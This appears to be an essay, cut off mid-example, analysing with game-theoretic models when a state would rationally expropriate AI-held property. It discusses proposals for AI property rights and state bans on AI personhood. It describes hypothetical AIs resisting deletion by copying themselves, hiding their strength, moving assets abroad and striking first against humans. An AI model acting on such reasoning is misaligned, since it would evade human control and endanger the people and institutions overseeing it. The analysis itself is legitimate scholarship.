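# Preventive Expropriation of AI-Held Property When AI Economic Power Is Rising

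## What preventive expropriation is and why the question arises

Preventive expropriation is the seizure of an owner's assets to stop that owner from becoming too strong to resist later. The reasoning is the same as in preventive war, where a state attacks a rival that is still weak but growing. AI holders have recently become a possible new target. These are AI systems that own property themselves, as distinct from the companies that build or run them.

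Suppose a country gave AI systems the right to own property some years ago. They now own data centres, a few power stations and shares in most large companies, which together make up about 5 per cent of the country's wealth. Their holdings double every three years, while everybody else's stay roughly flat. At that rate, the AI share will reach about 17 per cent after six years, 46 per cent after twelve and 63 per cent after fifteen. The AI holders have obeyed every law and paid every tax, and they promise to go on doing so. An official at the finance ministry believes them, but she also notices that the police could take over the data centres this year with a week or two of disruption. In fifteen years they probably could not, because the AI holders would by then own much of what the state depends on. Should the ministry take the assets while it can?

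Her reasoning applies even if the AI holders are not hostile, because she doubts only whether terms that a weak owner accepts will still hold once the owner is strong. Theorists of conflict call this a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to conflict but cannot trust each other to keep it. The distrust comes from a power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a conflict. The AI holders are the rising party because their chance is growing, and the state is the declining party. Whether seizure would be rational for the state depends on how far and how fast power is shifting, weighed against what the seizure would destroy.

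### The game behind the proposal

The scenario is worth considering because some scholars want AIs to hold property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, who teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong, argue for this as a way to protect people (Salib and Goldstein 2026). Their argument concerns future AIs that can carry out long plans in the world, have goals that conflict with human goals, and hold what the article calls moderate power. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but could still fare badly in a fight. The AI need not be conscious for the argument to apply, as long as it behaves as if it were pursuing goals and responding to incentives.

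Under present law such an AI belongs to the company that made it. The company may copy, alter, restrict or delete it, and often has good reason to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AI that reasons strategically will foresee its replacement and try to prevent it, perhaps by copying itself to computers outside the company's reach. The police and the government will then side with the company, so the AI has reason to treat people in general as its opponents. Salib and Goldstein call this the state of nature, because the law does not protect the AI.

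They model it as a game, meaning a list of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for every combination of choices. Players prefer outcomes with higher payoffs. The two players are "humans" and "AIs", each treated as a single actor, and each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

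| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore AIs, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for humans, and both attack. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, each player has a best choice whatever the other does, but when both make that choice, both end up worse off than they could have been. Here each side gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

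Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting uses some of them up, that striking is better than being struck, and that a two-sided fight destroys the most. They acknowledge that other models are possible. If a surprise attack brought only 2,500, for example, AIs facing peaceful humans would do better to leave them alone, and peace would become an equilibrium alongside war, which game theorists call an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape. That makes it a sound way to test a remedy, but weaker support for their claim that conflict will happen by default.

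### Why contract, property and the right to sue

Threatening to punish an AI for bad behaviour adds no deterrence if the AI already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing further to lose. The law could instead forbid people to delete AIs or rewrite their goals, while still letting owners put them to work. With suitable payoffs, this can deter AIs from war. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans who exploit AIs under these limits get 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get from war.

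The success is fragile, though, because no division works if the prize for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999. The AIs need more than 1,000 to stay obedient. Humans need more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone, which would invite attack. Together these shares exceed 3,999. Protections of this kind are also zero-sum, and because humans lose whatever AIs gain, AIs have good reason to doubt that humans will maintain the protections.

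So Salib and Goldstein turn to private law rights: the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Trade is positive-sum because each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, and contracts offer a solution to the commitment problem, at least on a small scale. A buyer and a seller who cannot rely on a court also face a prisoner's dilemma. In the article's illustration, honest exchange is worth 3 to each and no exchange is worth 1 to each, while a cheat who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with 0, so neither is willing to go first. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, the payoff from cheating falls to 2, and honest exchange becomes the better choice.

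A contract cannot secure peace directly, because if humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other and one side broke the agreement, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to enforce many small bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, and they expect the accumulated gains to make war unattractive to both sides.

The rights to own property and to sue are meant to make contracts valuable to AIs. An AI that cannot keep its earnings has no reason to earn them, as Salib and Goldstein had already argued for general readers in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024). An AI that cannot sue for harm is open to extortion, because anyone may threaten to destroy it unless it accepts their terms. Corporations, which are also non-human and can have goals that diverge from the public's, already hold all of these rights. Salib and Goldstein make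 no firm recommendation about votes, and they would withhold from AIs any right to improve their own capabilities, copy themselves without oversight, or enjoy full privacy.

Their reason for withholding a right to self-improvement bears directly on the ministry's problem. They argue that if people expect AIs to become dramatically more powerful, humans' grants of other rights may lose credibility. They make a related argument, the "Thucydides Trap", against bans on deletion. It is named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens. The trap is that a party that is stronger now and expects to be weaker later has a strong incentive to crush its rival at once. They argue that private law rights escape the trap because trade is positive-sum.

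It is not obvious that they do. Property is itself a source of power, as Salib and Goldstein accept, since an AI can spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Property rights give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but they may also feed the power shift that gives a state a reason to break it. In the state of nature, the first human party to move against an AI is its owner, a company that wants a better product. But once AIs own themselves and their earnings, they have no such owner, and the party with both the means and the motive to take their assets is the state, which also runs the courts that would have to stop it.

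### Who can own what under present law

In the United States an AI cannot own anything. A legal person is an entity with its own rights and duties. Humans and corporations are legal persons, but no AI system currently is, according to AI Frontiers' commentary *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026). The law treats an AI as an object, though courts have yet to settle which kind, such as a product, a service or a platform. Other countries decide the matter for themselves.

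Several states have gone further and banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho was first, in 2022, with a statute that denied personhood to natural features, animals, inanimate objects and AI, when its supporters were thinking mostly about environmentalists and animal rights. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and AI Frontiers lists Tennessee as the fourth state to enact a ban. Proposals have come faster since. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine legislatures with such laws or bills in June, and reported that Oklahoma's House had passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. In September, AI Frontiers put the number of states at twelve and did not include Oklahoma among those where a ban had become law.

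The wording of these laws varies, which matters for whether an AI could own property. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) describes it as excluding AI systems from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Corporations own property without being natural persons, so those words alone would not obviously stop a court from treating an AI as something like a company. AI Frontiers nevertheless interprets all four enacted laws as bans on legal personhood that broadly keep AI from holding rights.

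Other bills are more explicit. In Missouri, Senator Mike Moon's bill would declare AI a nonsentient entity that cannot own property or serve as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). A companion bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769*, defines "person" to exclude every AI system. Another House bill, *HB 2286*, would prohibit any government body from granting or recognising AI personhood. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would likewise declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. AI Frontiers lists Ohio's bill, with Missouri's and one from Wisconsin, among those that expressly deny AI the ability to own property.

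These laws change little for now, because AIs had no rights to lose. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers points out, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative, which common-law judges arguably could otherwise do.

The sponsors mostly worry that people will shift blame onto AI. Representative Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer". Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports his worry that companies would shift responsibility for car crashes onto their software. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator has the same concern about criminals. Ohio's sponsor has made a religious argument.

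Other writers fear that AIs will grow rich and powerful. In *The Rights Monster*, a 2026 working paper, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue that almost any right granted to AI starts a slide towards human disempowerment. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, also lists the accumulation of wealth as a real risk of AI personhood, but notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status.

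That observation already has some basis, because an AI can control assets that it cannot own. A company is a legal person that can hold data centres, shares and bank accounts, and its human owners can hand every decision to an AI agent. The enacted bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation, so it may be possible to set one up with AI agents in charge, according to AI Frontiers. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a similar entity, run entirely by an AI agent and modelled on the single-member limited liability company, a common business form with one owner. Senator Moon's ban on AI managers and directors would prevent this in Missouri.

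An AI can control money without a company by using a digital wallet. The wallet is software that stores a secret cryptographic key, and the digital currency's network will carry out any transfer signed with that key, whoever or whatever signed it. An AI agent with the only copy of the key therefore decides in practice where the money goes, but it has no legal title to the money. Since the AI is itself somebody's property, a court asked to name the owner would presumably look for the person or company behind it.

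A state that dissolved an AI-run company or froze an AI's wallet would be taking resources out of an AI's control, but it would not be expropriating an AI holder, because the law has never recognised an AI as an owner. Today an AI's owner can take what the AI has earned without consequence, as Salib and Goldstein stress. Wealth under an AI's control could grow and alarm a government whether or not the AI held title to it. Formal ownership adds a promise by the state to leave the assets alone, which raises the question of whether the state will keep it.

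### Four kinds of seizure

Expropriation here means that a state takes property without the owner's consent and without full payment. If the state bought AI-held data centres at market price, the AIs could spend the money on other data centres, and the power shift would continue. To prevent the shift, the state has to leave the owner poorer or pay in a form that the owner cannot use to gain power.

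States take property for other reasons too. To tell the reasons apart, one can ask whose promise about the future has failed.

| Kind of seizure | Why the state takes the assets | Whose promise fails | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | The owner will later be too strong to resist | The AI holder's promise to keep today's terms when it is stronger | Assurance that the power shift will stop, or that the owner cannot exploit it |
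| Pre-emptive | The state believes that the owner is about to attack | Neither side's: the state thinks the peace is already over | Evidence that no attack is coming |
| Opportunistic | The assets are valuable and the owner cannot resist | The state's promise to leave property alone | Someone able to make the state give the assets back |
| Punitive | The owner has broken a rule | Neither side's: the reason lies in the past | Evidence that the owner kept the rule |

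The contrast between preventive and opportunistic expropriation matters most, because the remedies differ. Suppose the country's constitution requires the government to return any AI-held property it takes, with interest, and the courts reliably enforce this. A government tempted by easy money would then have little to gain from expropriation. The official who worries about year fifteen would be no less worried, because she doubts the AI holders' promise and the clause strengthens only the state's. She might even object to the clause, since it would restrict her during the years when the state can still act.

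In a preventive seizure, the state breaks its promise to respect the AI's property because it cannot rely on the AI's promise about its future conduct. An AI holder that understood this could not protect itself merely by being honest, or by being worth more to the treasury over time than the state would gain by seizing its property this year. It would have to make its future conduct predictable to a state that expects to be the weaker party.

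### Hard cases

Real governments give mixed and self-serving reasons, so the definitions have to cope with awkward examples.

A government short of money might seize AI holders' shares and data centres, sell them, and tell parliament that it has averted a future danger. Whatever it told parliament, the seizure is opportunistic if the government would have acted even if AI holdings had stopped growing. Which assets the government takes and what it does with them are also evidence. A state afraid of AI power would be unlikely to sell the data centres to another fast-growing AI holder, or to take the shares because they sell easily and leave the power stations alone. Sometimes the fear of AI power and the need for money would each have been enough to cause the seizure. It is then both preventive and opportunistic, and solving the government's cash shortage would not have saved the property.

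Opportunistic expropriation can also be presented as punishment. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because the threat of prosecution let it extort their wealth.

Salib and Goldstein's own proposal includes a penalty that is harder to classify. They would forbid AIs to strengthen themselves in certain ways, and would set the penalty by how far the breach moved an AI towards becoming ungovernable, whether or not the breach had done any harm yet. Suppose an AI holder secretly buys chips to improve itself, and a court confiscates everything it owns. The breach has already happened, but the size of the penalty depends on a forecast. The confiscation is still punitive if an AI holder that obeyed the rule would have kept its property. It becomes preventive when no growing owner could have obeyed the rule, for instance when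 a new statute caps AI wealth below what holders already possess, treats the excess as an offence and confiscates it.

Preventive and pre-emptive seizure are easily confused when the threat is near in time. For example, an AI holder might be one day from buying the last independent power company, which would let it black out the capital. If the state steps in because it has intercepted a plan for a blackout, the seizure is pre-emptive. If the state has no sign of a plan and fears only the capacity, the seizure is preventive, even with a single day left. The two require different evidence. A pre-emptive claim depends on what the owner intends, which inspectors might be able to check. A preventive claim can be correct even if the owner has no hostile intention.

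Finally, a state could expropriate AI property through taxation, without seizing it by force. If AI wealth doubles every three years, it grows by about 26 per cent a year, and an annual levy of about 21 per cent, due after each year's growth, would hold it level indefinitely. Salib and Goldstein mention the worry that future governments could tax AIs so heavily as to make their contract and property rights trivial. A levy that applies only to AI holders, at a rate chosen to cancel their growth, is preventive expropriation by instalments. The same rate applied to all owners to raise revenue would just be very heavy taxation. A legal cap announced before any AI acquires property differs from both, because it takes nothing that anyone already holds.

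### What it means for a rights regime to survive

A rights regime survives if and only if the state has reason to honour it at every date, including dates when the state's power is about to fall. The state has reason to honour the rights at a given date if, based on the information it has then, honouring them from then on is worth at least as much to it as the best seizure it could carry out at that moment.

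A government's commitment to respect AI property can fail if there is even one year in which it would gain more by seizing that property. Suppose a finance ministry would gain from respecting AI property in every year of a fifteen-year period except the ninth, the last year before the AI holders can run their own electricity supply. AI holders that reason strategically can anticipate this, so in year eight they have reason to move assets abroad, hide them, or prepare for a fight. The ministry can anticipate that too, which makes year eight a good time to seize, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year. Salib and Goldstein describe the same problem with bans on deleting AIs, where both sides return to the state of nature and its one equilibrium once AIs expect humans to break the ban.

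The definition concerns reasons, so a regime that fails the test might still last for decades because a government is distracted or miscalculates, and one that passes might still fall because a minister acts foolishly. A regime's survival also does not mean that the rights are just or that AIs deserve them. The definition allows ordinary taxes and any penalties the regime itself lays down, because a state that collects them is honouring the terms.

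Whether an AI's property right survives depends on its terms, so a narrow right may last where a broad one fails. The state would never prefer to revoke a right to own a hundred dollars' worth of goods, however power shifted, but such a right would give an AI no reason to keep the peace. For the proposal to work, AIs must hold enough property to make conflict a bad choice for them, and the state must never come to prefer taking it all back.

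## How a shift in power can make seizure rational

Fighting wastes some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both know this, they could agree in advance on roughly the division a fight would produce and share what it would have wasted. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. To explain a war, one has to show what stopped the two sides from agreeing, not only that one side expected to win. The same puzzle arises when a ministry considers seizing AI-held data centres. Seizure would cause disruption and might fail, so some payment from the AI holders to the state should leave both better off than a seizure would.

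### The bargain that both sides prefer

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AIs and humans. Suppose two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a conflict, the winner takes everything, and the conflict destroys 20 per cent of the pot. Each side can therefore expect half of the remaining 80 per cent from fighting, or 40 per cent of the original pot. This is its reservation value, and it will reject any smaller share.

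A will accept 40 per cent or more. B also needs at least 40 per cent, so A can get at most 60 by agreement. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 40 to 60 per cent, and its width equals the 20 per cent that conflict would destroy. If A wins with probability p and conflict destroys a fraction d, the range runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the least B will accept. With his figures it also comes to 40 per cent, which would leave no range.

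Even when the state is very likely to win, some agreements leave both sides better off than a seizure attempt. Suppose an attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success and destroys 20 per cent of the assets' value whether or not it succeeds. The state can then expect 72 per cent of the original value and the AI holders 8 per cent. Both do better under any agreement that gives the state between 72 and 92 per cent and the AI holders the rest.

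An asset that is hard to divide can often still be shared. The owners of a power station, for example, can split its revenue. Even if they could not, Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the two sides could draw lots for the asset, with each side's odds the same as in a fight, and avoid the losses from fighting. They might still fight if each expected the other to ignore an unlucky draw. Powell concludes that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems as well.

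### What the rising party cannot promise

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, showed that the same kind of commitment problem appears in several earlier models, including models of coups, long civil wars and preventive war. According to his 2006 article, the problem arises when two parties divide a stream of benefits that arrives each period and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can use force to lock in a share of the whole stream, though this wastes some of it, and the amount each can lock in changes over time.

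AI-held property fits this description if the AI holders are growing stronger. The stream is whatever their data centres, power stations and shares produce. The state can lock in a share by seizing the assets, but its chance of success is falling. To prevent a seizure, the AI holders have to pay the state at least as much as it could get by seizing now. They can hand over everything the assets produce this year and promise generous payments in later years. But once they are stronger, they will have no reason to pay more than it takes to prevent a seizure then. The state can foresee this, so it counts only the later payments it will still be able to extract. If those payments plus this year's output are worth less than seizure, the state seizes.

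Courts can make commitments easier to enforce within a country than between countries, but they rely on the state to carry out their judgments. The AI holders could sign a contract to pay the state a fixed sum for thirty years, but if they will be able to resist the police in year fifteen, they will also be able to resist bailiffs sent to enforce the contract.

Seizure can be rational even if the state does not fear an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining party fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had also conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining power over it because the United States relied on oil. Similarly, a government might expect AI holders never to use violence and still fear the terms on which they would later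 sell it electricity.

Fearon also notes that the declining party, here the state, has a commitment problem of its own. If the state could bind itself to seize the assets in year fifteen unless the AI holders kept to the old terms, however poor its chances by then, the holders would have a reason to keep to those terms. But they know that in year fifteen the state would prefer a small payment to a seizure that would probably fail.

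### When seizure pays

A two-period model makes the condition exact. Suppose that the AI-held assets produce output worth 1 in each period and that the state values both periods equally. An attempt to seize the assets succeeds with probability q₁ in the first period and q₂ in the second. It costs the state c, and its outcome is permanent. If the attempt succeeds, the state keeps all the output from then on, and if it fails, the state gets none.

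By seizing at once, the state can expect 2q₁ − c. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first-period output, which is 1. In the second period the AI holders are stronger, and they offer it only its reservation value at that point, q₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q₂ − c. The cost is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the state does better to seize whenever

2q₁ > 1 + q₂.

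Suppose the chance that a seizure succeeds falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and an attempt costs 0.1. Seizing at once is worth 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, so the state seizes at once.

The cost of seizure makes no difference to the state's choice as long as a later seizure would still be worth trying, meaning that q₂ is greater than c. A higher cost makes seizure less attractive today, but it also weakens the state's threat tomorrow, so the AI holders will then offer it less by the same amount. If the cost were 0.5, the AI holders would not need to offer the state anything in the second period, and the state would compare 1.3 from seizing with 1 from waiting. Waiting would be the better choice only if the cost exceeded 0.8. Lasting damage to output does not cancel out in this way, because it reduces the value of what the state seizes.

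In this example, there is still a bargain that both sides prefer to seizure. If the AI holders paid 0.875 in each period, the state would get 1.75 in total, which is more than the 1.7 it expects from seizing. The AI holders would keep 0.25, which is more than the 0.2 at most that they could expect to have after a seizure. But in the second period they could pay 0.2 instead of 0.875, and the state would accept, because by then seizing would bring it no more than that.

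The official at the finance ministry believed the AI holders' promises, but whether waiting is the better choice depends on how firmly she believes them. Suppose the holders hand over the whole output in the first period and promise to treat the state in the second as if it were still as strong as before, which would give it 0.8. Waiting is then better only if she thinks there is more than a five in six chance that they will keep this promise.

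The state's case for seizure is much stronger if the periods continue forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the state values output one period away at 90 per cent of the same output now, and the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Seizing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 = 8.9. If the state waits, it gets 1 now and, from the next period on, a position worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9. That position is worth 2.61 after discounting by one period, so waiting is worth 3.61. The AI holders can still hand over only one period's output before the balance of power changes, but ten periods' worth is now at stake. The official would prefer to wait only if he or she were at least about 98 per cent sure that the holders would keep their promise.

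For any discount factor δ, the state seizes if q₁ − δq₂ is greater than (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)². This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rewritten in terms of the declining side's chance of winning instead of the rising side's. In the example, the left side is 0.63 and the right side is 0.101, so the state seizes. It would wait only if it were so short-sighted that it valued the next period at less than about 23 per cent of the present one.

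These results assume that the AI holders make the later offers and give the state only the minimum it would accept. If the state made the offers, it would give the AI holders only the minimum they would accept. If the AI holders would also lose 0.1 by resisting a seizure, they would settle for 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the second of two periods, and the state would keep 0.4 instead of 0.2.

| Case | Value of seizing now | Most the state can get by waiting |
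|---|---|---|
| Two periods, AI holders make the later offers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Two periods, state makes the later offers | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Endless periods, AI holders make the later offers | 8.9 | 3.61 |
| Endless periods, state makes the later offers | 8.9 | 3.79 |

The state seizes in all four cases. In the last one, resistance would have to cost the AI holders about 5.8 periods' worth of output before the state could extract enough from them to make waiting worthwhile.

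Powell's general condition corresponds to the cases in which the declining party has this bargaining advantage. Conflict is certain if, between this period and the next, the rising party's expected gain from force grows, after discounting, by more than the surplus. The surplus is the value of the whole stream less what the two sides could lock in by force today. In the endless example, the AI holders could lock in 0.9 now and 6.9 in the next period. With a discount factor of 0.9, their gain grows by 0.9 × 6.9 − 0.9 = 5.31. The surplus is only 10 − 0.9 − 8.9 = 0.2, so conflict is certain. Because Powell's condition is sufficient but not necessary, a smaller shift can also cause conflict if the rising party has the upper hand in bargaining.

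### Why speed decides

If power shifts slowly enough, the AI holders have time to hand over enough output to prevent seizure. With the same numbers and the AI holders making the offers, their position once the state's chance has fallen to 0.3 is worth 7.1, the whole stream of 10 less the 2.9 that the state can still command. At the start, the state can get 8.9 of the 10 by seizing, so it will leave them alone only if their prospects are worth no more than 1.1. They can reduce the present value of their prospects by handing over output while they wait, but they can hand over at most all of it. If they earn nothing for n periods and then hold a position worth 7.1, their prospects at the start are worth 7.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls to 1.1 after 17.7 periods.

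The fastest fall from 0.9 to 0.3 that never triggers a seizure therefore lasts 18 periods. The state takes the whole output in the first 17 periods and about 79 per cent in the last. Who makes the offers hardly matters here, because letting the state make them shortens the fall only from 17.7 periods to 17.4.

The state's chance of winning also has to fall slowly at first. In the first period it can drop by only 1.2 percentage points, because a state that is almost sure to win can hardly improve its position by waiting. By the seventeenth period it can drop by 6.6 points. If it fell by the same amount in every period, the whole decline would have to take at least 50 periods.

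A state that begins with a 70 per cent chance has less to gain from seizing, so its chance can fall to 30 per cent in eight periods without making seizure rational. The shift must be slower if the state is more patient. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fall from 90 to 30 per cent must take at least 38 periods. The shift must also be slower if output is growing, because the AI holders then have to use a small current output to compensate the state for losses from a larger future one. If output and the cost of seizure both grew by 5 per cent a period, the minimum would rise from 18 periods to 34.

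In the ministry's case, AI holdings rose from 5 per cent of national wealth to 63 per cent in fifteen years. Suppose that the state's chance of a successful seizure fell from 0.9 to 0.3 over the same period, and that its annual discount factor was 0.9. Even if the state took all the output for fifteen years and the least it would accept afterwards, waiting would be worth about 8.5, less than the 8.9 it could get by seizing at once. Taking all the output for three more years could just prevent seizure, but the AI would then own property for eighteen years without earning anything from it, and so would have little incentive to keep the peace.

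A shift in power that looks harmless from year to year can still lead to seizure. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, found that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. The seizure model can produce the same delay. Suppose the state's chance of success starts at 0.9, falls by one percentage point a period for five periods, and is then about to fall by five points in a single period. The state leaves the AI holders alone for five periods and seizes in the sixth, just before the large drop, so the five periods without seizure did not prove that the AI holders were safe.

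Ordinary economic growth has often been too gradual to provoke preventive conflict. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points to Japan and West Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. They chose not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them a security threat. Goldstein expects AI power to rise less smoothly. He argues that more computing power and data make AI systems steadily more capable, that some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and that AIs may speed up the improvement of AI. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Goldstein's arguments are about capabilities, though, and a more capable AI is harder to expropriate only if it can use its capabilities and property to resist or evade seizure.

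### How AI holders might respond

AI holders that understood the state's reasoning would not simply wait for the seizure. Some of their possible responses would make it more likely.

AIs might hide their strength, as states do. Fearon describes how Japan did this before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, but the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan knew much more than Russia about the quality of its own army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. It could not easily share this knowledge, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

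Hiding strength can go wrong for an AI holder in two ways. The first is that the state knows a growing AI has a reason to look harmless. Suppose the state's chance of a successful seizure appears steady at 0.9, but the state suspects that the AI holders are concealing something that will cut it to 0.3 next period. In the two-period model, the state seizes if it thinks the probability of this is above one in six. With endless periods, a probability of about one in fifty is enough. Evidence that the AI is harmless therefore does little to reassure the state unless the AI holders could not have faked it.

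The second is that an AI holder that hides its current strength makes seizure look easier than it is. If the state's true chance of success were 0.5 now and 0.3 later, seizing would be worth 0.9 and waiting up to 1.2, so the state would wait. But if it wrongly believed its present chance was 0.9, it would seize.

AI holders might also move assets out of the state's reach. Suppose the state's chance of seizing whatever remains in the country is 0.9 in both periods and nothing else changes. Waiting is then worth up to 1.8 and seizing 1.7, so the state has no reason to seize. If the AI holders could move half of their assets abroad before the second period, the state could expect only 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 from a seizure then, and waiting would be worth at most 1.35. The state would do better to seize now, even if the AI holders have no plans to leave. Assets already abroad are safer, so the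 danger is greatest when the state can see that assets could leave and most of them are still in the country.

AI holders might instead strike first. In the two-period example, holders that foresee a seizure can expect at most 0.2. If a surprise attack on the state's ability to enforce its laws gave them a 30 per cent chance of keeping everything, they could expect 0.6, less the cost of attacking. The state can work this out too, and each period it waits gives them another opportunity to attack. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works the same way as a shift in power, because a party that bargains gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If conflict destroys 20 per cent of the prize, no peaceful division is stable once attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

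Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, use the term "Hobbesian trap" for cases in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first. A state that began with a preventive motive could fall into this trap and acquire a pre-emptive motive as well. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war on its own, since European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first but had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks such advantages more often aggravate other causes of war by narrowing the range of stable agreements. The AI holders' case would fit this pattern, because the power shift would already have narrowed that range.

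The AI holders would do better to give up some of their strength, if they can. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to transfer or limit the sources of its new power to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. In the two-period example, the state has no reason to seize if its chance of success in the second period is at least 0.8. If the AI holders could fix that chance at 0.8, they would keep 0.3 of the second period's output, which is better than the 0.2 they could expect from a seizure. They might do this by handing over some of the assets, such as the power stations, instead of only the income. A handover changes the balance of power at once, whereas a promise of income depends on the AI holders' later goodwill. It works only if they cannot quietly rebuild what they gave up.

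### Whether the assumptions matter

The model makes several simplifying assumptions: both sides know the odds, a seizure settles the matter permanently, and the state and the AI holders each act as a single party with a single aim. Baliga and Sjöström make similar simplifications in their survey and note that other researchers have relaxed all of them.

The problem remains when the state is unsure of its future odds. If it cares only about its expected gain, an uncertain future chance of winning has the same effect as a known chance equal to its average. Uncertainty also adds a separate cause of conflict, because the two sides can disagree about the odds. Suppose that conflict destroys 20 per cent of the pot and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent. Each will then demand at least 56 per cent, so no division can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties with the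 same information should not disagree in this way, so the disagreement has to come from something one side knows and has a reason to conceal or misrepresent. Goldstein thinks that AIs and humans would be especially prone to disagree. Nobody can turn a score on a test of AI abilities into a probability of victory, there is no history of such conflicts to learn from, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.

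A seizure might not settle matters, because the AI holders could earn their way back within a few years even if the state took every data centre. In the endless example, though, seizing would still beat waiting if it gave the state the output for six periods and nothing after that.

A failed attempt also may not end the conflict, since the AI holders might retaliate. This danger can make them less safe, because it weakens the state's future bargaining position far more than its present one. Suppose a failed seizure would cost the state a further 4, equal to four periods' output. Today the state fails only one time in ten, so the value of seizing drops from 8.9 to 8.5. Later it would fail seven times in ten, so its reservation value would drop from 2.9 to 0.1, and waiting would be worth only 1.09.

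Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, makes a more basic change by treating war as a costly bargaining process instead of a single lottery. He finds that even fully informed states may fight when some agreements would leave both better off. Costly conflict is therefore possible without assuming that one battle decides everything, although the particular threshold for seizure does depend on that assumption.

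Conflict can also be rational when power is not shifting, because deterrence is expensive. The state might keep its chance of success high by paying for extra police, backup power and its own data centres, but it would have to pay for them every year. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower raised the possibility that the long-term cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers to fight when the cost of fighting is less than their combined spending on deterrence. A state that seized AI property for this reason would be confident that it could control the AI holders but unwilling to keep paying to do so.

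The most doubtful assumption is that there are two parties, each of which acts as a single unit. AI holders may have little in common, which makes it unclear whose strength is rising. Governments are divided too, and Powell shows that this can lead to conflict when a unified state would prefer to settle. Suppose the party in power must give its domestic rivals at least 20 per cent of whatever the state obtains, and would get only that 20 per cent itself if it lost office. It has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office if it settles with the AI holders. A successful seizure would be popular and raise that chance to 90 per cent. The seizure has a 90 per cent chance of success and destroys 20 per cent of the assets' value.

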